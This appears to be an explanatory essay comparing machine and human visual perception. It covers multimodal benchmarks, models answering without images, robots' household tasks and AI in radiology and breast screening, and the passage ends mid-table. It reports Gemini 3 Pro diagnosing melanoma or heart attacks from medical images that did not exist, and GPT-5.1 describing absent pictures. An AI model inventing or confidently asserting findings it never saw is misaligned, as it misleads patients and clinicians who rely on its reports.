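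Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* that most of CLIP's advantage came from the variety of its training pictures rather than the use of captions. A model that has seen sketches and tilted furniture on the web isn't facing a new kind of picture when a test contains them. CLIP may therefore score well more because fewer kinds of picture are unfamiliar to it than because it handles unfamiliar ones well. This distinction hardly matters in everyday use, but it matters to the claim that machines are close to general capability, which by definition includes unfamiliar tasks.

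*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures. By then, the best models did better than people on most of the sets, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. There had been less progress in making the models' mistakes resemble people's. Different models tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, while people tended to fail on others.

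More recent evidence is patchy but shows large remaining weaknesses. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, most multimodal benchmarks still consist of everyday photographs with simple questions, and models that do well on them may do much worse on medical images, charts or pictures in unusual light. A 2025 study of 16 models, cited by Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, found that the models recognised Western things well but did poorly on things from Asia and Africa.

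Moving the camera hurts a robot's performance more than rewording its instructions. *Do What You Say* (2025) presents a method that checks a robot's planned actions before it carries them out. In simulated household tasks, the method succeeded more than 91% of the time when the instructions changed but only 45% under a severe visual shift, and the next-best method was over 17 points lower. Replacing irrelevant objects in the scene made little difference to most methods.

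Adversarial images, which are altered to make a model misclassify them, also remain a problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report a model that correctly classified 74% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, a test with tiny images where accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%. They estimated that human accuracy on the adversarial images would level off near 90%, because some attacks alter such small images so much that the original label no longer fits.

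### Answering without the picture

A multimodal model gets a written question along with the picture, and it may be able to answer from the words alone. The answer by itself doesn't show whether the model used the picture, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, so researchers also test the model without the picture and compare the results.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed the images from tests of seven open models, which anyone can download. Their main test was POPE, which asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. Accuracy fell from 94–98% with the photograph to 50–57% without it, about what guessing yields on a yes-or-no test. When the team added "unknown" as a third option, most models still never chose it without a picture. Several answered "no" to every question, which is right half the time on POPE.

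Partial damage had less effect. With three quarters of each photograph blacked out, Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest of the seven models, still scored 81%, down from 96%. It kept 84% of its score and two thirds of its lead over guessing. Lan and colleagues think this suggests that models rely more on the general scene than on detail. But the object may be in the visible quarter, and a person who glimpsed a baseball pitch would also guess that there was a glove. Without people's scores on the same damaged pictures, we can learn little from this result about how machines differ from people.

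The team got more telling results when they replaced the object in question with something else, which made "yes" the wrong answer. The six models they report still said "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. The sample was only 117 pictures, but even 27% is far too high for a model that checks whether the object is there.

Leading commercial models got much further without pictures, on harder tests. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and report that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio makes no allowance for guessing. If $A$ is the accuracy with pictures, $A_0$ the accuracy without them and $c$ the score from guessing, the share of real success that survives is

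$$\frac{A_0 - c}{A - c}$$

The table applies the formula to results from both papers. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions, MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions, and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images. A-OKVQA has questions about everyday photographs, and its guessing score assumes the usual four options.

| Test and model | With pictures | Without | Guessing | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
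|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 0% |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B | 90% | 51% | 25% | 57% | 40% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 20% | 47% | 25% |

About half of GPT-5.1's success on the three expert tests needed no pictures, while Gemini 3 Pro depended on them more. In Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without pictures and gained another 37 points with them. This contradicts their statement that every model scored more without pictures than it gained from adding them.

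Some of the accuracy that survives without the images comes from legitimate knowledge. A doctor who reads a patient's age and symptoms can often make a good guess before looking at the scan. But a model can also learn the habits of the people or programs that wrote the questions. To find out how far such shortcuts can go, the team took a small text-only language model and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. Suppose "no fracture" is the right answer to nine out of ten of the training questions that offer it. A model that learns this pattern will be right about nine times out of ten when new questions from the same source offer that option, without seeing the X-rays.

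On a held-out set of questions, the text-only model beat every leading multimodal model and scored over 10% higher on average than radiologists. A score above the radiologists' on this test is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The text-only model had trained on more than half a million questions in the same format, so its result doesn't prove that the other models also relied on patterns in the text. This shortcut would probably fail on questions from another source, where those patterns no longer hold, so a hidden shortcut often goes unnoticed until there is a distribution shift.

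Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning existing tests by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its picture. In their trial with three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions. That overstates the problem, because three models guessing at random among five options would produce at least one right answer on 49% of questions, so the method would remove about half of a flawless test. It also tends to leave questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15% on the cleaned MicroVQA, less than guessing would give. The researchers advise against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three tests both before and after cleaning, and second and third place swapped on two of them, so here too the order held up better than the scores.

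### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system does on a particular occasion (performance) from what it is able to do (competence). Linguists have long made this distinction for people, who can lose track of a long sentence when they are tired without having forgotten their grammar. Firestone argues that researchers readily allow for this in people but often take a machine's error as proof that it lacks the ability.

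Adversarial images are one of his examples. People cannot see the tiny changes that mislead a network, so weaker eyesight, as well as better understanding, may help them resist the attack. He recommends giving people and machines the same limits, for instance by blurring the machine's input or making people choose from the machine's list of labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tried the second method in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed people strange patterns that networks had mistaken for objects, and people picked the network's label from a list more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found much weaker agreement between people and networks in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, and the level of agreement depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose.

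Test scores can overstate a machine's ability or understate a person's. The text-only X-ray model scored well although it could not read X-rays. ImageNet's second annotator often recognised an object but lost the point by overlooking its name on a list of 1,000.

Without a test, a claim of hidden competence could be used to excuse any failure. The usual test is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the system then succeeds. Vo and colleagues did this with four open models and questions such as what year a pictured actor was born. They first discarded every question that any of the models could answer from a blank picture. Then they checked whether a model recognised the actor by asking whether the picture showed him and whether it showed each of three other people. If the model recognised him but got the year wrong, they asked again with his name in the question. A model that now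 answered correctly could recognise the actor and knew his birth year, and had failed only to connect the two.

The team also trained a small program to predict the kind of failure and supply a matching remedy, which raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. Not all of that gain came from abilities the model already had, because one remedy was to give it the missing facts.

GPT-5.1 provides a similar case. Asadi and colleagues gave it questions without their pictures. When they didn't mention that the picture was missing, it often described one and reasoned from the description. When they told it and asked for its best guess, its accuracy on the same questions was lower in all three tests they tried. The lower score understates how well it can answer from the words alone, so researchers who use such guesses to find questions that need no picture will miss some of them.

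People who use these systems have to judge them by how they perform. Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, repeating each request 200 times. Its frequent answers included melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. The model may well be able to notice that a file is missing, but that ability would not help a patient who was diagnosed with skin cancer after their photograph failed to upload.

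## What can people still see that machines miss?

People are still far more reliable than machines at following one line through a tangle, counting objects in a crowd and judging whether a car will fit into a gap, none of which takes expert knowledge. In 2026 three research teams published tests of such tasks. On two of the tests, people scored above 93% while the best model got about half the questions right. Such differences have tended to shrink quickly, though, and the way researchers choose the questions makes it hard to tell how often models would fail in the same ways in everyday use.

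### A tangle, a parking space and 106 rings

In one picture, long winding lines cross one another as they run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The task is to say which bin each object goes into. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two. In its written reasoning, it traced the cup's line turn by turn but switched to a different line at one of the crossings.

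The puzzle is one of 388 in BabyVision, a test that Chen, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Baby Vision* (January 2026). They based the questions on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The questions cover four skills: noticing fine detail, following lines, picturing objects in three dimensions and continuing visual patterns. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and got 94.1% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 49.7%, and the next-best model, GPT-5.2, got 34.4%. One kind of question involves counting the blocks in a stack, including those hidden behind others. The adults got all of these right, while none of the leading commercial models got more than 20.5% right.

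Chen and colleagues also tested 80 children from one school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds and about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds, while most other models scored lower than the three-year-olds. The children answered only 20 of the questions, so a 20-point gap is four questions. A different set of 20 questions could easily have moved a model past a whole age group. The 49.7% comes from the full test, which no child took, so it can't be compared with the children's scores.

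Another picture shows two parked cars, and the question is whether a vehicle would fit in the space between them. Nothing else in the picture gives the scale, so the viewer has to judge it from the cars. This is one of 522 tasks in a test by Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, and another company, Elorian. Guo, Gu and colleagues describe the test in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026). Some tasks use still pictures and others use silent video. Every task is about something that a scene implies but doesn't show, such as why somebody in a video stops chasing a bus.

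People and models answer in their own words, and a language model checks each answer against a list of required points. Twenty annotators scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra came first among 25 models with 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6%. Astra's score fell to 6.6% without the pictures and videos, so this test depends on seeing, unlike the expert tests, on which GPT-5.1 could achieve about half its success without the pictures.

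HumanSightBench is the largest of the three tests, with 2,876 questions. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, published it in November. Viewers get some of its questions wrong if they see what is usually there instead of what the picture shows. A speech bubble in a comic contains the misspelt word "cirto", and four leading models all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". Another picture hides a panda in zigzag stripes. Astra, given three tries, answered cat, cat and tiger. A third question asks how many rings have the same colour as one marked ring. The answer is 106, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121.

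Astra got 65.6% of the questions right in at least one of three tries, the best result of eight models. On the 131 counting questions it scored 27.5%, and no other model did better.

| | BabyVision | Humanity's Sixth Sense | HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Questions | 388 | 522 | 2,876 |
| People | 94.1% (16 adults) | 93.1% (20 annotators) | no overall score; three reviewers checked each question |
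| Best model | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra, best of three tries) |
| Removal of questions that models solved | none described | none described | yes |

### How large is the gap?

HumanSightBench's scoring makes models look better than they are, because one right answer in three is enough. Suppose Astra had the same chance $p$ of answering each question correctly and its three tries were independent. Then

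$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.656, \qquad p \approx 0.30$$

and it would score only 30% with a single try. In reality it probably gets some questions right every time and others never, so all we can say is that its single-try score lies between 22% and 65.6%. The human reviewers had no such help. All three had to find the right answer independently, or a further reviewer had to confirm the question after one of them slipped.

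The choice of questions makes models look worse than they are. After the human checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already solved. They don't disclose which models they used or how often a model had to answer a question correctly for it to be removed. If a model fails 500 of 10,000 everyday visual questions, or 5%, and the screening removes nine out of ten of the questions it can answer, 950 of those remain alongside the 500 failures. The model then scores 66% on the finished test, about the same as a model that fails a third of everyday questions would score on an unscreened test.

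Astra's result therefore proves that a gap exists, since Astra failed about 990 questions three times in a row and people had solved nearly all of them within a minute. But the result doesn't show whether somebody who used Astra all day would meet such a question every few minutes or once a week. Su and colleagues describe the scores as a diagnosis of the questions they kept, not an estimate of how common such errors are. ZeroBench, a set of visual questions from 2025, gives even less information about ordinary use, because its questions were chosen to make "an impossible visual benchmark" for the multimodal models of the time.

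Some of the questions are also harder for people than the test's purpose suggests. The reviewers had 60 seconds per question, which leaves little more than half a second for each of the 106 rings, even ignoring the time spent on rings of other colours. The team's own rules call for removing questions that need a lot of counting by hand.

Humanity's Sixth Sense gives better evidence of the gap's size, because Guo and colleagues describe no step that removed tasks for being too easy for models. They did, however, select for human agreement. Reviewers rejected 85% of the 3,466 tasks that annotators wrote, many because the answer was a matter of opinion. People do well on questions that people agree about, so part of the 93.1% human score comes from this selection. Annotators who know they are writing a test for AI may also choose scenes they expect to confuse it.

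Agreement matters most for the tasks about people's intentions and relationships, which were the hardest group for 21 of the 25 models. Astra scored 46.1% on them and the annotators 89.1%. Guo and colleagues caution that a narrow group of annotators can agree on an interpretation of someone's behaviour that people elsewhere would not share. They treat scores on intentions and beliefs as measuring agreement with the annotators.

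Other researchers have found much smaller gaps on similar material. *Perception First* (2026) reports on a test of 172 questions about what a video implies. The best system tried there scored 81.2% and 78.9% on the test's two measures, against 83.0% and 85.6% for people without special training. On the videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense, Astra scored 51.1% and people 91.9%. Both tests require viewers to infer what is not shown, but the gap is about 41 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense and about 2 or 7 points on the other test, depending on the measure. With only 172 questions, a gap of 2 points is about three answers. The size of the gap in video understanding thus depends heavily on who wrote the questions.

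Equal overall scores can also hide a difference in how well people and models read body language. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell from a recording if two people know each other. In its results, the best models matched a human crowd on overall accuracy. But the models' top score was 66.7% both with audio alone and with video included, so the video added nothing. People did use what they saw, and the crowd reached about 72% with video.

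### Do models lose what words can't hold?

Chen and colleagues propose a single explanation for all the failures on BabyVision, which they call the verbalisation bottleneck. If a model turns a picture into words before it reasons, it loses details that no ordinary sentence records, such as the exact curve of an edge or the point where two lines cross. Words are enough for some scenes, such as "a red car on a road", but not for tracing a tangled line. A person can follow the line with an eye or a finger without describing it.

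Taken literally, this explanation is wrong for most multimodal models. They divide the picture into small patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and process those lists together with the words of the question, rather than writing a caption and discarding the picture. The numbers can preserve details that have no name. The explanation is more plausible for the next stage, when the model reasons in writing and each step builds on what the earlier steps put into words.

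Chen and colleagues' direct evidence is mainly four worked examples, including the bins, in which a model's written description went wrong. Such examples can illustrate a cause but can't show how common it is. The team also trained a small open model on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded it for right answers, which mostly encourages longer and more orderly written reasoning. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It lost one point on following lines, the skill hardest to put into words, but gained about six points on each of the other three skills.

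That is what the explanation predicts, but the test has only 83 questions on following lines. One point is about one question, so a real gain of six points could go unnoticed. The model also got 13 points worse at puzzles about rotated patterns, which Chen and colleagues class as fairly easy to describe.

Letting systems draw their answers, which should help if words are the main obstacle, did not by itself solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested image generators, which had to trace the route or circle the odd one out. The best of them solved 18.3% of 280 puzzles and none of the mazes or line puzzles. This result can't be fairly compared with those of models that answered in words, because a drawn route had to match the correct one exactly, and a program built to make attractive pictures may be poor at puzzles for many reasons.

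#### The same puzzle in pictures and in text

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the explanation. Many of its puzzles show a three-by-three grid of photographs with one missing. The photographs follow a rule, such as each row containing three different colours, and the model picks the missing one from four options. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 50% of the puzzles whose rule concerned a single property. When it was given a short description in place of each photograph, such as "3 blue globes", it solved 85%. On harder puzzles that combined several properties, it solved 34% from the photographs and 66% from the descriptions.

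GPT-5 could therefore apply the rules much better than its scores on pictures suggest, and much of the trouble lay in getting the facts out of the photographs. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues attribute this trouble to the step from picture to symbols. GPT-5 failed to find the right words, even though a description like "3 blue globes" holds everything the puzzle requires. The problem therefore differs from the similar-sounding verbalisation bottleneck, in which words are too poor to carry the information.

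Small mistakes in reading the photographs may be enough to explain this. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one photograph at a time, it named the colour correctly in 97.6% of cases and the number of objects in 94.2%. A puzzle contains 12 photographs, eight in the grid and four as options. If mistakes are independent, the chance of reading all 12 correctly is

$$0.976^{12} \approx 0.75 \text{ for colour}, \qquad 0.942^{12} \approx 0.49 \text{ for number}$$

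GPT-5 averaged 78% on the colour puzzles and 45% on the number puzzles. It correctly named the direction an object was facing only 49.6% of the time, and it scored 29% on the direction puzzles, barely better than guessing. The match between its reading accuracy and its puzzle scores is partly luck, because a solver can often manage without one of the 12 photographs and a wrong reading can still lead to the right option. Still, a model that reads single pictures well can fail half the time when it has to combine a dozen of them.

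People would probably do better than machines on these puzzles, but nobody measured that. The five people in the study took only the simplest part of the test, in which they chose which of four small patches fills a hole in a photograph, or which picture matches one that is mostly covered up. They averaged about 91% on that part, while GPT-5 scored 31%, and guessing gives 25%. GPT-5 did better on larger versions of the images, so part of its trouble was that it received too little detail.

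#### Lines got easier and counting did not

HumanSightBench gives another reason to doubt that the main obstacle is details that can't be put into words. If it were, following a line should be among the last things models learn, but Astra solved 84% of the 25 line-tracing questions within three tries, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 28%. Counting has remained the weakest skill, although its answer is a single number. A defender of the explanation could reply that the process of counting is still hard to put into words, since a person counting rings has to keep track of which ones they have already counted. In the ring puzzle, the models wrote down coordinates for rings region by region, which looks like a poor written substitute for keeping one's place in the picture. Their totals ranged from 16 to 171.

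Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers on Humanity's Sixth Sense by cause. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction someone faces. Another 41% came from failing to infer something out of sight, and only 5% from faulty logic. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them made the same kind of mistake.

Some of these errors disappeared when Guo and colleagues gave four models software tools to inspect the material again, for instance by zooming in. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, taking a median of 72 steps per task. The best result, again Astra's, was 59.3%. Across all four models, failures fell from 944 to 759, but the models mistook objects that overlap in a flat picture for objects that line up in space almost as often with the tools (101 times) as without them (102 times). A closer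 look at a flat picture adds detail but no depth, yet people can usually tell overlap from alignment in the same picture.

Longer written reasoning has raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. Models that reasoned before answering did a little better on BabyVision and clearly better on VisRes. In *Perception First*, every added reasoning step lowered the score, and a prompt to look for depth cues lowered it by 5.8 points because the model changed answers it had already got right. Written reasoning seems to help when a puzzle has a rule to find and to hurt when the model's first impression was correct.

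Models can also see the right things, describe them correctly and still give a bad answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures with, for example, several cars of different colours and asked "What color is the car?" The models named a single colour more than 95% of the time. When told to list the candidates first, many listed every car and still chose one. With that instruction, the share of sensible answers, which named all the cars or asked which one was meant, ranged from 15% for the weakest model to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking the cars in the picture made little difference to four of the five models. When the researchers added instructions to inspect, judge and then decide, all but Gemini gave sensible answers 87% to 91% of the time, and Gemini stayed at 89%.

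A person might also answer "red" if one car stands out, assuming the speaker means that one, so the 95% overstates the fault. The lists are harder to excuse, because a model that has just written down three cars has already put the relevant information into words and then failed to use it.

The verbalisation bottleneck is therefore at best one cause among several. It explains the failures on lines and hidden depth better than those on VisRes, where a few words were enough, or on the cars, where the words were right. Most of the VisRes failures are misreadings, which sharper images and better training can reduce without any new way of reasoning.

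### How quickly the gaps close

ClockBench tests whether models can read the time from a clock with hands. People get about 90% right. The best model score rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 50.6% by early 2026, closing about half the gap with people.

Scores on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test nearly tripled in about ten months, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reported in September 2026. Testers assembled three IKEA products with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs at various stages. A model receives a photograph, the official instructions, and tools for enlarging images and running code. It has to determine whether there is a mistake, at which step it happened and roughly what it is.

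| Model | Score on the furniture test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the leader in November 2025) | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 80% |

With 60 photographs, the margin of error around the 80% is about 10 points either way, far too small to account for a rise of 52 points. The report includes no human score, so the remaining gap between models and people is unknown. According to the report, Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models nearly always assumed there was a mistake and then looked for one, while early models from Anthropic and OpenAI often found nothing. A model with either habit would get some answers right without examining the photographs carefully.

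Humanity's Sixth Sense is too new to have a history of scores, but it tested models of different ages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5%, and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, compared with 53.6% for Astra. These models came out before anyone could train on the finished test, so their gains reflect better models and not practice on its questions. Some of the test's pictures and videos may have been in their training data, though, because they came from public websites.

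Practice is a possible explanation for tests that have been public for longer, and two experiments indicate how much it can help. Training on Chen and colleagues' 1,400 puzzles raised scores by less than 5 points. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 images for each type of task in the simplest part of VisRes, and its score rose from 24.5% to 43.7%, less than half of what people scored. Both teams used small models, and a large developer could do much more. Still, a modest amount of practice material isn't enough to reach a human score on such tests.

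Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's Astra is the best model overall on Humanity's Sixth Sense, but it scored only 22% on questions about what someone or something can physically reach, and extra thinking time didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on the same questions. There are few of these questions, but the difference suggests that current methods can produce the skill and that Astra happens to lack it. By contrast, every model did badly on counting in HumanSightBench. Before Su and colleagues added Astra's final results, 62% of the counting questions had been missed by all eight models in all three tries, compared with 16% of the questions overall.

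### Seeing well enough to act

A robot tidying a kitchen has to use what it sees at every step. Robots complete 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. That is far below models' scores on still pictures, but household tasks also take grip, balance and planning, so the figure doesn't measure perception alone. The low figure fits Moravec's paradox, which was about moving as much as about seeing.

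A figure as low as 12% doesn't mean that robots fail at most of their movements. If a task has $n$ steps and a robot succeeds at each with probability $q$, it completes the whole task with probability $q^n$. With 20 steps,

$$0.90^{20} \approx 0.12, \qquad 0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$$

A robot that gets nine steps out of ten right would therefore finish 12% of its tasks. To finish 90% of them, it would have to get 199 steps out of 200 right. Real robots can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, which makes the requirement less strict, but noticing it takes much the same skill as finding the mistake in a half-built IKEA cupboard.

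A model that reads a picture correctly 95% of the time scores close to perfect on a test, but in a kitchen it would misread something in almost two out of three tasks with 20 steps. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, tools helped least with the judgements a robot needs most often, such as how far away a shelf is and whether a pan will fit on it. The models in the furniture test were also far too slow for a robot that has to look again after every movement. The fastest, Astra, took about three minutes per photograph.

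## Did human-level perception scores replace the people who did the work?

Machines have reached human-level scores in reading medical scans, but they have not replaced radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Ten years later the United States has about 10% more radiologists, and hospitals can't hire enough. Machines have taken over much more of the work in transcription and content moderation. Driverless taxis now carry large numbers of passengers, though this happened years later than forecast.

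### Hinton's forecast

Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to a coyote that has gone over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no objection from the other researchers on stage. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows from the prediction only if a hospital no longer needs radiologists once AI reads scans better than they do.

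Published scores seemed to support the prediction. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues reported in 2016 that a Google network graded photographs of the retina about as well as eye specialists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) reports that CheXNet, a 2017 network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In 2018 a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist passed a trial with 900 patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the system detected the disease in 87.2% of people who had it (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people who did not (its specificity).

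The table shows what happened to the profession. The number of training places comes from Mousa and the other figures from Quiroz-Gutierrez.

| US radiologists | Figure |
|---|---|
| Number in practice | up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Caseload | up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Training places | a record 1,208 in 2025, up 4% in a year |
| Advertised vacancies | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |

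The vacancy count comes from a recruiting platform, which benefits from talk of a shortage. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000, probably from the previous year's survey, and 48% above its 2015 level. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so pay rose only about a tenth after inflation. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, but technicians take the images, so their shortage is not evidence about who can read them.

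Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. He thinks he got the direction right but overestimated the speed, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

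### What the early tests left out

CheXNet's score measures only how well it detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Mousa explains that most radiology models detect a single condition in a single type of image. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans.

Running many such models side by side doesn't add up to a radiologist, because their false alarms accumulate. Suppose a hospital checks every scan with 50 models, each of which wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. The chance that a healthy patient gets a clean result is

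$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

so 92% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm. Even if each model wrongly flagged only 1%, about 39% would. Every one of the 50 could still beat radiologists on its own benchmark.

The test scans were also easier to read than those seen in practice. Developers usually leave out scans that are blurred, badly angled or hard to diagnose. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because they cause bright streaks on the scan.

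Scores also fall at new hospitals, a case of distribution shift. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. The networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the others, so a network could use an X-ray's source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Developers often don't check for this. Of the models in 2024 with a stated number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

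Most benchmarks also compare a machine with a doctor, while hospitals have the two work together. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) more accurately with software that marked suspicious spots. By 2010, US clinics used such software on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, the seven that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

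Doctors may have trusted the software too much. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which specialists using the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% on the same films without them. The difference was largest when the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

### How well current systems read scans

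Multimodal models can attempt a whole diagnosis instead of checking for one condition. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave five of them 50 deliberately difficult cases, without medical histories, and asked for the most specific diagnosis. Exact answers earned one point and partly correct answers earned half a point. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 30%. Scores on such cases don't show how often a model would be wrong in routine work.

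Two months later the same team reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51%, in CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The title may be wrong, because the original paper's figures for the trainees conflict. It gives their overall score as 45%, but its breakdown by type of scan gives 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages about 56%. Gemini led by the equivalent of three cases if the overall score is correct, but was still behind the trainees if the breakdown is.

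The lab's second version has 200 cases and also tests whether a model's confidence is justified. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer given with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A reader who answers every case with high confidence and gets 120 right would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. A reader who answers 140 cases with the same confidence, getting 110 right and 30 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 60 would score 1,100 − 300 = 800, despite fewer correct answers.

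Radiologists scored 988.7 on this measure, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The difference between the two measures matters because a hospital saves a radiologist's time only on cases that nobody has to check. If a model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, somebody has to check every case.

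In two press releases, companies that build specialised models claim more. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Harrison.ai's model scored 86.5 on a British radiology exam with a pass mark of 73.2, and that no other model the company tested passed. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes an internal study of 237,905 scans, in which models that draft whole reports raised the detection of important findings by about 40% on average. That figure measures what the models added to radiologists' reports, so it can't show whether the models or the radiologists missed more.

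#### Trials in breast screening

The strongest evidence on doctors working with AI comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

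In a later trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed within about two years of a clear screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed that AI doesn't increase these cancers by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set, but it did not show that AI reduces them.

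Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening with AI found more cancers. If the rate of later cancers had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.76} \approx 78\%$$

Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

Screening programmes elsewhere have had similar results. The German and Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* and the British ones from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

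| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women without AI | With AI | Reduction in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
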